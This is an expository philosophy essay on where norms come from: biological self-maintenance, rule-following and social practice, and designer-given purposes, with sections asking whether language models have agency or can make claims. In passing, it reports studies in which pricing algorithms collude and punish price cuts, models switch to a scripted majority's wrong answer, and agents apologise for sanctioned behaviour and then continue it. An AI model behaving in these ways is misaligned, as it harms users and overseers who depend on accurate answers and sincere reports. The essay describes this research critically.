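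The reply is convincing about agency as a subject of study, but it does not support the view that norms come from self-maintenance. Ball says that cells can make errors in copying DNA only because there are goals to fall short of, and that "evolution introduces goals". Ball is therefore closer to DiFrisco and Gawne than to Barandiaran on the source of norms.

Others have defended talk of goals, some more boldly than others. *Mind Everywhere* (2026) openly proposes a partial return to describing cells in mental terms. It defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means, and an agent as any system that can promote its goals, which includes cells and social groups. These definitions don't claim that cells think as people do, but they leave open how to tell what a cell's goals are. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron,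 2026) defends goal-based explanations on practical grounds. They can be shorter than a full account of the steps involved and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, though they risk leaving things out.

The closure account survives most of this criticism. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that the parts of a cell depend on one another and together maintain the cell. They deny only that calling the cell an agent adds anything. Biologists can also test claims of closure by blocking a process and seeing whether the rest of the network runs down. But the account cannot supply all the norms that biologists use, as the antechinus shows.

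### Could a machine have norms of this kind?

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to large language models, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. They conclude that the models fail the individuality and normativity conditions and partly fail the asymmetry condition.

A language model lacks individuality because its activity does not produce it or even directly affect it. Writing an answer neither preserves nor damages the stored numbers that make up the network. The model also fails the normativity condition because it does not generate its own norms or goals. Whether it meets the asymmetry condition is less clear, because it produces its side of a conversation but is not the origin and sustained source of the exchange.

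Barandiaran and Almendros also consider what engineers add to make models behave more like agents. A model that plans, uses tools and works for hours without a new prompt comes closer to being the active side of its exchanges. But it could do all this without maintaining itself in any way, so the other two objections would remain. They describe a language model as a "library-that-talks", which can carry out tasks that have a purpose without having purposes itself, but they do not conclude that such models are trivial.

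Suppose someone gave a model a bank account, and it took on paid work to rent the computers it runs on. If it earned too little, it would stop running. Its activity would help to maintain the conditions it depends on, which is a step towards closure. But it would still depend on chips, power stations and repair crews that it does nothing to maintain. The running process would be fragile in the way closure requires, but the network would not. After the process stopped, a copy of the network could sit on a disk for years and start again unchanged, whereas a cell that stops falls apart.

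Barandiaran and colleagues said in 2009 that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that groups of people, and systems made up of a person and a machine, can meet the three conditions without being alive themselves. They meet them because they have living parts, so a person working with a language model could form an autonomous system even though the model alone is not one. Tomczyk leaves wholly artificial systems for separate treatment, but suggests that an autonomous one would function just like an organism without being biologically alive. This supports the idea that organisation matters more than chemistry, but she gives no example of a machine with the right organisation, since every case she defends depends on living parts.

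Tomczyk and Barandiaran draw on enactivism, which holds that a mind develops through a body's active dealings with its surroundings. Enactive AI would try to build machines on this principle. *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) describes how one might start with what metabolism does for an organism and look for more abstract principles that an artificial system could follow. The system would have to maintain itself, adapt, and interact with its environment in ways that help sustain it. López-Díaz and Gershenson also allow that such machines may be possible.

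An engineer could easily imitate self-maintenance by giving a robot a number called "energy" and programming it to shut down when the number reaches zero. The robot would then have to find charging points to keep running. But the engineer chose that rule and could delete it without making the robot any less able to work. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a component acts as an external constraint on a system if it enforces a fixed norm whatever state the rest of the system is in. For the norm to be the robot's own, running out of energy would have to damage the parts that keep the robot going, and the robot's own activity would have to repair or replace them.

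Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, think machines are unlikely ever to get this far. Organisms have to work constantly against decay, and they make their own chemical components and reproduce. Soto and Sonnenschein say that a machine that seems to be an agent reflects the agency of its makers. This is a fair description of the robot with the energy counter, but it is weaker as a prediction about all machines, because the way agency arose in the history of life need not be the only way.

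Even a machine that maintained itself would get only some of its norms from doing so. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill incorrectly is usually in no danger, and may even be slightly better off if the mistake saves them money. Self-maintenance does not explain why the total is still wrong, and some philosophers think that only a community can set standards of that kind.

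## Norms set by social practice

If a community's standard is what makes the total on a restaurant bill wrong, the natural explanation of the error is that the diner was following the rules of addition and slipped. But following a rule takes more than doing what it requires. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in *Language, Rules and Behavior*, gives the example of an animal trained to sit up at a snap of the fingers. Its behaviour fits that generalisation, but we would hardly say that it acts on a rule of sitting up. It conforms to the rule without obeying it. Someone who obeys a rule acts as they do because of the rule, so the rule must somehow be part of what produces the action.

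In Sellars's view, a rule has the form of a generalisation, but someone who holds the rule tends to make the generalisation true by refraining from whatever would break it. Most of these generalisations are still false, since people break nearly every rule now and then, and something that nobody could break would hardly be a rule.

### Rules for applying rules

The simplest way for a rule to produce an action is for the agent to have the rule in mind and apply it. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains several examples that raise problems for this idea. In one, a pupil turns print into handwriting using a table with printed letters in one column and handwritten letters in the other. We would read the table straight across, but this pupil always writes b for A, c for B and so on, with a for Z. Wittgenstein thinks we should say that the pupil too is working from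 the table, though he reads it along slanting lines.

Any explanation of how to apply a rule must itself be applied, and people can misapply it. A teacher could draw arrows on a table to show a pupil how to read it, but the pupil might misread the arrows too. Wittgenstein imagines a person who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back to the wrist. If following a rule always required consulting another rule first, nobody could ever start. People do follow rules, for example when they add up a bill, so there must be a way of following a rule without consulting another.

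### The pupil who writes 1004

Wittgenstein's best-known example is a problem for the view that a rule is just a regularity in what people do. A teacher trains a pupil to write out series of numbers in response to orders such as "+2", and tests him on numbers up to 1000. The teacher then asks him to continue the "+2" series past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples would not help, because they fit what he is doing. He naturally understands the order as we would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000 ...".

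A little algebra shows how general the problem is. Number the terms of the series from zero, so that term *n* is 2*n* and term 500 is 1000. Now consider the formula

2*n* + *k* × *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)…(*n* − 500).

This formula gives the same terms up to 1000, whatever number *k* is, because one of the factors is always zero. From term 501 onwards the formulas give different answers (unless *k* is zero), and we can choose *k* to make the next term 1004 or any other number. The pupil's past answers therefore fit infinitely many rules. Whatever he writes next will follow some of them and break others, so we cannot tell from his past answers that 1004 is a mistake.

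His present inclinations do not show it either, since he is inclined to write 1004. If the rule were whatever he is inclined to do, he could never get it wrong. We might say instead that the teacher meant him to write 1002. Wittgenstein accepts this in one sense, because the teacher would have answered "1002" if asked. But the teacher had probably not thought of that step, and certainly not of every later one.

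Any norm that comes from a finite history faces a version of this problem. The bird that learned to eat red pellets had eaten them only before today, so its record also fits a rule of eating red pellets until today. Millikan's approach to functions suggests replying by describing what succeeded in the most general way that explains the success. The date did nothing to make the pellets good to eat, so we leave it out. In the pupil's case, the rule the teacher was using presumably explains the teacher's past approval, which suggests looking for the norm in the people who do the training.

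### Behaviour that fits a pattern because of training

Wittgenstein asks what a signpost has to do with what a walker does. He first suggests that the walker has been trained to react to signposts in a certain way. An objector complains that this explains only how the walker came to go by the sign, not what going by a sign is. Wittgenstein replies that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. He says little about how the training and the custom fit together.

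*Meaning as Functional Classification* (Sellars, 1974) gives a fuller account, based on what Sellars calls pattern-governed behaviour. Such behaviour fits a pattern because earlier reinforcement strengthened the learner's tendency to do what fits and weakened the tendency to do what does not. The learner need not intend to fit the pattern. Sellars compares this behaviour to the dances of bees, which natural selection shaped as training shapes a child's behaviour.

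A child learning to talk begins by making noises that merely sound like "This is red". The parents encourage the noises when something red is in view and discourage them otherwise. They know a rule that the child does not, which is that children ought to call red things red. Sellars calls this an "ought-to-be", a rule about how things should be rather than what someone should do. Similarly, people ought to feel sorrow for someone who is bereaved, although nobody can simply decide to feel it. The parents infer from the rule about red things what they themselves ought to do to make the child conform to it, and the child comes to conform because they do it.

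Training also covers the steps from one sentence to another, and from a sentence such as "I will now raise my hand" to raising the hand. Much of it is learning what to avoid. Someone who seriously says "It is not raining", but would just as readily say that it is raining and not raining, has only made the sounds.

This account stops the regress of rules for applying rules. Suppose Jones thinks that all men are mortal and concludes that no non-mortals are men. Smith starts from the first sentence, reasons that anyone entitled to it is also entitled to the second, and then states the second. Sellars says that only Jones is inferring the second sentence from the first, while Smith is reasoning about what he is entitled to say. Jones needs no rule in mind, because training has given him the habit of making such inferences. Later he can learn to state the rules, use them to criticise his own reasoning,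 and train other people.

Sellars's explanation is historical, and it passes the error test. If the child calls a tangerine red, the local explanation runs from eyes to brain to mouth, just as it would if the child called a tomato red. But the history lets us call the remark a mistake, because the parents trained the child to say "red" of red things.

So far the child resembles the bird, but their norms have different origins. Suppose that, in bad light, the parents several times praised the child for calling an orange ball red. If past rewards set the standard, the child who calls the ball red again is right, because that answer was rewarded. By the parents' rule, the child is wrong, and so were the parents when they gave the praise. Sellars's norm comes from the rule the trainers were trying to teach, which their rewards may not match.

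This also partly answers the objection that a norm set by learning, like the bird's, comes too late to help cause the behaviour it applies to. The parents had the rule in mind before their child could speak, so Sellars counts it as part of the explanation. Strictly speaking, the parents' thoughts about the rule are the cause, since they would have trained the child in the same way if they had been wrong about what "red" means. Still, the rule has a place in the causal history of the child's behaviour that the bird's norm lacks in the history of the bird's.

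The parents learned the rule from their own parents, and so on back. This leaves open how the first rules started, and what makes "+2" the rule that any generation teaches, rather than one of the endless alternatives that fit everything that generation has approved so far.

### Commitments, entitlements and precedents

The American philosopher Robert Brandom, who builds on both Sellars and Wittgenstein, tries to answer these questions in his 1994 book *Making It Explicit*. He claims that communities institute norms through the way their members treat one another. If a diner says that the bill comes to 60 pounds, the others take the diner to be committed to the bill being more than 50 pounds and to have ruled out 55. They may ask how the diner knows. If the diner can show the working, they treat the diner as entitled to the claim and may rely on it themselves. Brandom calls keeping track of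 these commitments and entitlements "scorekeeping".

People can treat an action as wrong without stating a rule, for example by driving the offender away. The first norms could therefore have existed in practice before anyone could put them into words. But if "correct" meant whatever the community lets pass, this would be the regularity view applied to a community instead of a pupil. A community's past approvals are also finite, and its members can all be wrong, as when everyone at a restaurant table agrees on the wrong total for the bill.

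Brandom replies that treating something as correct can itself be correct or incorrect. The diners assess one another's assessments, and no one's assessment is final, not even the majority's. This allows for shared mistakes, but it means explaining norms by attitudes that are themselves subject to norms. Brandom accepts this, though anyone who hoped, like Millikan, to explain norms by facts that involve no norms will find the account incomplete.

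He explains how a norm's content becomes definite by comparing the process to the way judges work from precedents instead of a written statute. Suppose courts have held the keeper of a bear liable for the harm it did, because bears are dangerous animals, but have cleared the keeper of a sheepdog. A judge must now decide about a tame elephant. The earlier decisions fit both the principle that wild species are dangerous and the principle that an animal is dangerous if it is likely to attack. The judge looks for a principle that makes sense of the past decisions, perhaps treating one or two as mistakes, and uses it to decide the case.

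A judge's decision becomes a precedent, but it has authority only to the extent that later judges treat it as following from earlier decisions. Each judge is therefore answerable both to past decisions and to future judges. Brandom thinks that ordinary concepts acquire their content in the same way, with each new use of a word acting like a judge's decision.

On this view, the history that sets a norm is still going on. What past hearts did for animals is settled, but a later court can decide that an earlier one misunderstood what "dangerous" had meant all along. The comparison with courts also makes the pupil's case less mysterious, because each new decision rules out some of the principles that fitted the earlier ones, though it always leaves others. But courts have rules about who counts as a judge and which decisions bind which courts, and judges do not make all of these rules by deciding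 cases. People talking over dinner have no such hierarchy, so it is less clear whose later judgment a speaker has to satisfy.

### Can a lone organism be wrong?

If norms depend on people assessing one another, a bacterium may seem unable to have any. In *The only wrong cell is the dead one* (2013), Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo argue that it cannot. They are responding to Barandiaran and colleagues, who require an agent to regulate its behaviour by its own norms. Heras-Escribano and colleagues argue that a lone organism has only dispositions, which are tendencies to do certain things in certain conditions. A sugar cube, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water even if it is wrapped in plastic and never gets wet.

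Heras-Escribano and colleagues' main example is Manolo, a heavy smoker who is disposed to light up whenever he sees a cigarette. A doctor warns him that he is likely to develop a chronic lung disease if he keeps smoking, and he realises that he must stop. The urge is as strong as before, but he no longer acts on it. According to Heras-Escribano and colleagues, his disposition is now restrained by a norm that comes from someone else. Nobody can correct a bacterium in this way, so they see no place for norms in explaining what it does.

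The example shows that people can resist their inclinations, but it is weak evidence that only a norm from other people can hold them back. The doctor tells Manolo about his lungs and does not threaten to punish him. Manolo could have reached the same resolution alone after noticing his cough. Inhibition is also common inside cells. For example, *E. coli* suppresses production of the enzymes that digest lactose when glucose is plentiful.

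Heras-Escribano and colleagues draw a better argument from Wittgenstein's remark that nobody can obey a rule "privately", because thinking one was obeying it would then be the same as obeying it. Suppose the pupil lives alone and decides for himself what "+2" requires. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so the word "right" has no use. Heras-Escribano and colleagues conclude that a rule-follower must be able to distinguish what is correct from what only seems correct, and that people learn to do this only when others correct them. Following a norm therefore requires a community that has shared criteria and sanctions mistakes. They grant that cells have goals and can succeed or fail, but deny that a cell's behaviour is ever correct or incorrect.

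A defender of biological norms can reply that something can malfunction without anyone there to correct it. A deaf ear is defective even if its owner lives alone and has no concept of hearing. Heras-Escribano and colleagues say that, where behaviour only expresses dispositions, we cannot tell a failure of the cell from the effect of a hostile environment. But Millikan's account of normal conditions lets us make this distinction for the magnetic bacterium that dies in the southern hemisphere. Its chain of magnetic particles works as its ancestors' did, but the direction of the magnetic field has changed. If the particles had not lined up in a chain, the fault would be in the bacterium. Heras-Escribano and colleagues say that explaining adaptation requires evolutionary history, so they should be able to locate the fault this way.

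Their argument applies better to obeying a norm than to being subject to one. A bacterium does not obey rules, because it has no idea of what it ought to do. Sellars's child has no idea of the rule for "red" either, yet the child's early remarks can be correct or incorrect. This suggests that a learner can be subject to a norm without being able to tell what is right from what seems right. It does not show that norms can exist without a community, since the child has one.

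Even a person may not need someone around to correct her. Suppose a castaway cuts a notch for each day and finds, when the full moon arrives a day early by her count, that she must have missed one. Her count had seemed right to her but was wrong, and she discovered the mistake by herself. A follower of Wittgenstein could answer that she learned to count from other people. If that is enough to meet the social condition, then the condition concerns her history, and she could still meet it if her community had since died out.

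The argument that norms come from social practice is strongest for norms such as those of addition, chess and the use of words. A diner can get the total of a bill wrong while every organ in the diner's body works properly, but a heart can fail without breaking any rule that people have made.

### Whether a language model can make a claim

People treat language models' sentences as right or wrong, so the models seem to be candidates for this kind of norm. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses Brandom's theory to argue that they are not participants in their own right. In an exchange between a person and a model, the person decides whether an output is correct, and people are accountable for acting on it. An output's standing also comes from what people do with it, so an output that nobody reads has none, and one that somebody reads and rejects counts as a rejected move. A model's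 false statement is still wrong, but in Fenoglio's view it is not the model's own mistake, because the model has not undertaken a commitment that would make it one.

Fenoglio holds that greater ability would not enable a model to undertake commitments, because that requires a social position. Only an agent that others can challenge and sanction, and that bears the consequences of losing their trust, can undertake a commitment. No benchmark could show that a model occupies such a position, just as no test of legal knowledge could show that someone is a judge. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems this standing. This concession is important because, if communities confer standing, the exclusion of artificial systems depends partly on what communities choose to do.

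Leighton takes a more permissive view of large language models (LLMs) in *Do LLMs Speak?*, arguing that they already take part in linguistic practice because they are sensitive to its norms. When a model answers that the capital of France is Paris, for example, people use the answer to plan journeys and draw conclusions, and the model can adjust what it says if someone corrects it. But Leighton argues that models do not own their claims, because they do not treat them as commitments for which others can hold them accountable.

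Leighton and Fenoglio agree about most of the facts, and both deny that a model is a responsible speaker. They disagree about whether responding to correction is enough to take part in the practice. The disagreement matters little for judging a sentence, since "The capital of France is Lyon" is false whoever or whatever produced it. It matters more for deciding whether the model has failed by a standard of its own.

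### Norms among groups of models

Models increasingly deal with one another, and might develop norms without human judges. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose a way to find out that makes no assumptions about what goes on inside the models. They borrow the starting point from research on animals, where a search for human-like psychology could miss norms that work differently. Their method has three tests:

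1. The members of a group must come to behave more alike.
2. The way they react to one another must maintain the pattern. This requires that they can affect one another, that each behaves as if something is at stake for it, and that the others can improve or worsen what is at stake. To test this, researchers remove the means of reward and punishment and see whether the pattern disappears. A pattern that outlasts its enforcement still counts if the same community once maintained it.
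3. Similar groups in similar conditions must be able to settle on different patterns.

The second test excludes animals that all drink at the only water source. The third excludes competition that always has the same outcome. Anagnou and Salge give the example of trading firms racing to send data between Chicago and New York. A dedicated cable cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. The firms race because they affect one another's profits, but no group of firms settles on being slow. By contrast, when Calvano and colleagues let learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market, the algorithms kept prices above the competitive level and punished price cuts with temporary price wars. The prices they settled on varied across 1,000 runs with identical settings.

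The clearest case among language models is a naming game that Ashery and colleagues ran in 2025. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each chose a name from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. An agent had a record of its last five interactions but was not told that it belonged to a population. The populations reliably settled on a shared name. That name differed from run to run, although the populations favoured some names more than individual agents did. Anagnou and Salge count the result as a norm.

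Larger groups can give a different result. Flint and colleagues (2026) used four models and eleven pairs of competing words, with the same points and memory. To study large populations, they replaced the models with simulated agents that chose words with probabilities taken from each model. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Above it, the pattern fails the third test because preferences from the models' training, amplified by interaction, already determine the outcome.

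Agreement with a majority can also look like a norm when it is not one. Zhu and colleagues gave models questions that the models could answer correctly alone, but first listed several participants who had all given the same wrong answer. The models often switched to that answer. The other participants were lines of text that could not react, so nothing in the experiment maintained the conformity. Anagnou and Salge call this conformity an emulated regularity, a copy of a human pattern that human communities once maintained. In a later study by Bito and colleagues, five of six models conformed more when, for example, their vote was public or would count in a performance review. This suggests that other agents' reactions could affect such behaviour, but it does not show that groups of models have formed a norm in this way.

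| Case | Do they behave alike? | Do reactions maintain it? | Could it have settled differently? | Norm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals at the only water source | Yes | No | Not needed for the verdict | No |
| Trading firms racing for speed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Model agreeing with a scripted majority | Yes | No | Not needed for the verdict | No |
| Naming game with 24 agents | Yes | Yes | Yes, within limits | Yes |
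| Naming game above the threshold size | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Fenoglio denies that the conventions in the same game by Ashery and colleagues are norms, because the agents do not keep track of commitments and a convention gets its standing only when people assess it. The two papers use different definitions of a norm. Anagnou and Salge's tests identify patterns that a group maintains through reward and punishment. Brandom would also require that an agent that punishes another be open to correction for doing so.

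There are hints of this among models. In a study by Horiguchi and colleagues, agents could punish cheats and anyone who failed to punish cheats. When the researchers prompted the agents to be very bold and vengeful, almost all of them cheated in two of ten runs, and agents that punished cheating were themselves punished. The researchers think the other agents judged the punishment disruptive. The agents were therefore responding to one another's sanctions as well as to the cheating. It is harder to say whether they treated the punishment as incorrect or merely reproduced the way people talk about troublemakers.

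Anagnou and Salge note that an agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, and then carry on as before. If harsher sanctions change only the apology, they affect nothing the agent has at stake. Researchers should therefore measure what agents do, not how they describe it. Measuring behaviour could also help test part of Fenoglio's claim, since a speaker who bears the consequences of a false statement should have a reason to be more careful next time.

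The naming game cannot show what models would treat as important if nobody told them. Ashery and colleagues listed the rewards in the prompt and instructed each agent to collect as many points as possible. The agents settled among themselves which name to use, but the researchers decided that a mismatch counted as a failure. Anagnou and Salge want to compare such games with tasks in which the model must set its own priorities, for example as a purchasing agent told to "get a good deal" while also trying to be helpful to the seller's agent.

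## Purposes that artefacts get from designers and users

In the naming game, a mismatch counted as a failure because the researchers decided that it did. People also set the standards for clocks, engines and most other machines. A slow clock fails because people want it to show the right time, though the slowness doesn't harm the clock. If its owner stops it for good and keeps it as an ornament, the stopped clock need not be faulty. On the common view, a clock has only a derived purpose, which comes from the purposes of its designers or users, so a broken clock fails by their standards rather than its own.

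Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, quotes the philosopher Saul Kripke, who wrote that we cannot tell by examining a machine as a physical object whether it has malfunctioned, because that depends on what its designer intended.

Many philosophers treat meaning in the same way. An encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people write and consult it for their own purposes. If someone put its contents into a computer that answered typed questions, a naive user might mistake the computer for a person, but its goal of answering correctly would still come from people. Intentionality is the property of being about something, and philosophers call it derived in such a system. Philosophers who think that human thoughts do not get their meaning from anyone else's purposes say that people have original intentionality.

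### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett rejects this contrast. In 1985 he suggested to Jerry Fodor and other philosophers that they begin a discussion of misrepresentation with a simple case, a vending machine that accepts a fake coin. Fodor immediately replied that the case was irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett then built much of his argument on the vending machine case.

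Dennett describes a machine that sells soft drinks in the United States. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine's coin tester goes into a state he calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some worthless metal discs, called slugs, also put the tester into state Q, by the same laws of physics. Nothing in the mechanism makes the tester a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and slugs. It counts as a quarter detector because the people who build, own and use the machine want it to accept quarters. They also decide how reliable the tester needs to be. If slugs became common, they would pay for a better one, but while slugs are rare it is cheaper to accept the losses.

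Panama's quarter-balboa coin is worth the same as a US quarter. American mints struck these coins from the same stock as quarters, and standard vending machines cannot tell the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from quarters. If our machine ends up in Panama, Dennett's verdicts about it depend on how it got there.

| Where the machine is | Why it is there | Coin | Is accepting the coin an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
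| United States | Its makers built it to take quarters | Quarter | No |
| United States | Its makers built it to take quarters | Quarter-balboa | Yes |
| Panama | Someone sent it by mistake | The first quarter-balboa | Neither an error nor correct |
| Panama | A drinks company chose it to take quarter-balboas | Quarter-balboa, even the first | No |
| Panama | A drinks company chose it to take quarter-balboas | US quarter | Yes |

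Nothing inside the machine changed on the way, so a local explanation would be the same in every row. But someone has selected the machine for a new job. Dennett considers adding a simple memory, a counter that reads 1,435,792 after ten years in the United States and that nobody resets. He thinks that if the drinks company chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, this record of quarters is irrelevant, and accepting the first quarter-balboa is not a mistake from force of habit. Natural selection also gives old parts new jobs, as with the panda's "thumb", which is an enlarged wrist bone.

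The verdict on the machine that arrives by mistake is the least convincing. A customer who puts in a quarter-balboa and gets a drink is also a user, and will think the machine has worked properly. The makers, the owner and the customer may want different things from one machine, and the common view leaves open whose purposes determine what counts as an error. Dennett admits that even the drinks company's choice settles less than it seems to, since whoever made the choice may be a fool. Someone can set out to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. He advises judging what a thing is for mainly by what it does well.

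Dennett's opponents can accept most of this, because they regard talk of a vending machine's mistakes as a figure of speech. They disagree when he applies the same reasoning to people.

### The robot that guards its owner

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need protection and energy for about four hundred years, and you cannot count on your distant descendants to provide them. A fixed installation could not move if someone decided to build a motorway through it, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot.

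The robot has to find fuel, notice danger and move out of its way. It must make its own plans, since you will be unconscious. Other people's robots may compete with it for energy and water, so it needs a way to judge when cooperating with them is worthwhile. It will form goals that you never thought of, and some of its projects may last a century. Some may be bad for you, for example if another robot persuades it to abandon its mission.

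On the common view, all this planning is only a simulation of planning, and the robot's purposes are still yours. Dennett replies that we are in the same position. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as "survival machines", which natural selection shaped in ways that preserve their genes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The robot's purposes all derive from the purpose for which its owner designed it.
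2. Our purposes derive in the same way from natural selection, which designed us to preserve our genes.
3. So if having derived purposes means that the robot has no real purposes, we have none either.

Dennett thinks that people's purposes are real even though they are derived, and that a robot's could be too.

Dennett anticipates the objection that the robot's owner wanted something, whereas genes want nothing and natural selection has no foresight. He replies that selection can favour a design for one reason rather than another, even though nothing in the process represents the reason. He also thinks the lack of foresight is an advantage, because if every purpose had to come from an earlier purpose that somebody had in mind, the chain could never begin.

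The objection still shows that the argument uses "derive" in two senses. The robot's purposes come from what somebody wanted, while ours come from a process in which nobody wanted anything. But it is not clear that this helps the common view. If natural selection can give us purposes of our own, it could also give them to a second robot, identical to the first, that it had produced from simpler machines. A defender of the common view would then have to say that the first robot lacks purposes of its own merely because an engineer foresaw and wanted what it would do, and it is hard to see why that should make a difference.

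Domestic animals are a real-world parallel. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd, and a dog that will not herd fails by the shepherd's standard. We do not conclude from this that the dog has no goals of its own. A thing can have both a derived purpose and other purposes, so showing that the robot's owner had a use for it does not settle whether the robot has purposes of its own.

### Is there a real difference?

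Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, argues that organisms are intrinsically purposive, meaning that they act on their own behalf to maintain their organisation, whereas machines are extrinsically purposive, working towards ends that are useful to someone else. A machine lacks organisational closure because its parts existed before the whole did and an outsider has to decide when one needs replacing.

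Nicholson shows how this affects functions with a comparison from the philosopher Peter McLaughlin. An elephant's heart pumps blood, which is good for the elephant. An air conditioner's pump circulates cooling fluid, which helps the air conditioner to work, and that is good for its owner. The air conditioner as a whole therefore has a function, whereas only the parts of the elephant do. Nicholson allows that people give animals and plants additional functions by domesticating them.

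Elephants and air conditioners do differ in this way, but the difference is in how they are organised, not in where their purposes come from. If chemists assembled a working cell from molecules, it would have closure like any other cell, and it seems it would be intrinsically purposive even though it had designers. Dennett's robot would fail Nicholson's test if it could not rebuild its own parts, but not merely because someone had designed it.

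Paul Davies draws the opposite contrast. In a passage that Bauer quotes, Davies says that intentions fix the functions of artefacts but "nothing fixes the functions of natural systems". He thinks that design requires a designer, so hearts only seem to us to be for something. Bauer, who wants to defend natural functions, explains the challenge behind this view, which is that people's norms affect what they do, whereas a supposed norm for a lineage of animals seems to play no part in whether the lineage survives. If Davies is right, a broken clock has malfunctioned but a diseased heart has not. This would rule out Dennett's comparison between us and the robot. It would also rule out using biological functions to explain how thoughts can be mistaken, which is why Bauer resists it.

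Millikan thinks artefacts and organisms have their purposes in fundamentally the same way, so she takes examples freely from both. She argues that all purposes depend on patterns of causes like those that establish biological functions. The comparison is easiest for mass-produced goods such as can openers, which a factory keeps making because earlier ones opened cans and people therefore bought them.

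The purpose of a new invention is harder to explain by its history, because no earlier versions have succeeded. Bauer gives the example of the apparatus that the American inventor Samuel Langley built to provide the initial lift for his Aerodrome, an early aircraft. It failed and, according to Bauer, the laws of physics made success impossible. Millikan's derived functions can cover this case, because evolved capacities for forming and carrying out plans produced Langley's intention, and the intention produced the apparatus. The duckling's memory of its mother is a similar case.

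If Millikan is right, a single theory of failure can cover both clocks and hearts. A clock forgotten in an attic would still be supposed to tell the time, whatever anyone now wants from it. A weaker form of the common view could still be true, since people's wishes are part of the history that gives a clock its purpose, but not part of the heart's history. But that difference alone would not show that either purpose is less real than the other.

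One could also reject the contrast by leaving out history. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) identifies intentionality with the existence of a finite structure that generates correct outputs over some domain, whether in silicon or in living tissue. It does not address how the structure came about. The vending machine makes this approach difficult, because its structure is the same in both countries but which of its outputs are correct depends on where it is and why it is there.

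### Dretske's argument against artificial intelligence

In *Can intelligence be artificial?*, Dretske (1993) concluded that it cannot. As Butlin reports the argument, genuine intelligence must be a product of learning, and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. The first claim rests on Dretske's conditions for action, which require an internal state to gain control of behaviour through learning because of what it indicates. If a designer gives the state this control, the behaviour is explained by the designer's knowledge, not the machine's learning.

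Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, gives the example of an eight-digit binary entry in a computer that means "load address 3 into register 6". The first four digits set off an operation and the last four indicate a location, because engineers built the computer to treat them that way. The same digits could have stood for something else. We can explain what the computer does by citing what the entry means, but the entry has that meaning only because of the engineers' design and our interpretation.

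Dretske had a further reason to exclude meanings that come from other people. He compared explaining thought to writing a recipe, in a passage reprinted in *Robot Intentionality III*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi. A recipe for candy that lists candy as an ingredient does not explain what candy is. Likewise, we cannot explain how a machine thinks by citing what other people take its states to mean, because their interpretations are thoughts too.

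This reasoning excludes instincts as well as computer programs. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest, which removes its rivals for food. The chick surely has no idea of this, but Dennett thinks the behaviour still has this point for the cuckoo. Dretske wrote to him that there are no innate beliefs, and that an animal's reasons explain only behaviour that it acquires during its life. Dretske could therefore accept half of Dennett's argument about the robot. In his view, neither the cuckoo nor the robot gets reasons of its own from what natural selection or an engineer built into it, whereas people have such reasons because they have learned.

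Butlin finds Dretske's conclusion about machines surprising, because *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in connectionist systems, which are networks of simple units whose connections change with training. People build these networks but do not set each connection by hand. The conclusion is even more puzzling because Dretske wrote in letters to Dennett that "we could (logically) create an artifact that acquired original intentionality", though not one that had it when it was created. He supposed that Dennett's robot would probably acquire some in its first days or years of service.

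Perhaps Dretske meant "artificial" to describe the intelligence and not the machine. On this reading, people could make a machine that became intelligent, but they could not build the intelligence into it. His argument would then apply to everything a designer builds in, but leave open whether a machine could become intelligent by learning. Grzankowski, who takes much from Dretske, thinks machine learning could in principle produce original intentionality.

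A reply in the same journal, *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), argues that designers can do more than Dretske allowed. It distinguishes acquiring a state that represents something from having a state that comes to represent something. A designer could install a state "destined" to acquire a particular meaning once the machine starts interacting with its surroundings. For example, engineers might give the robot a state that responds to fuel depots and makes it approach them. At first the connection would exist only because the engineers put it there. If the robot kept it because approaching depots brought fuel, and would otherwise have lost it, the robot's own experience would help to explain its later behaviour. The engineers could still have predicted what the state would come to represent.

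Fodor raised a different problem, which Dennett endorses. In Dretske's theory, a state can misrepresent something only after learning has fixed what it means, so the learning period has to end. Fodor asked whether anything marks its end. A robot that went on learning for four centuries would have no such moment. Dretske could reply that the robot's successes so far set a provisional standard, by which it could already make a mistake on its second day. But that standard would change as the robot learned, so the same response to the same depot could be a mistake one year and correct the next.

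## Which learning histories give a machine goals

Dretske required learning for agency, but machines learn in several ways, and some of these do not seem to give them anything like a goal. Butlin argues this using the example of AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues built in 2012 to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, AlexNet receives a picture and assigns a probability to each category. A program compares this output with the correct label and slightly changes the network's weights, the strengths of its connections, to make the correct answer more likely next time.

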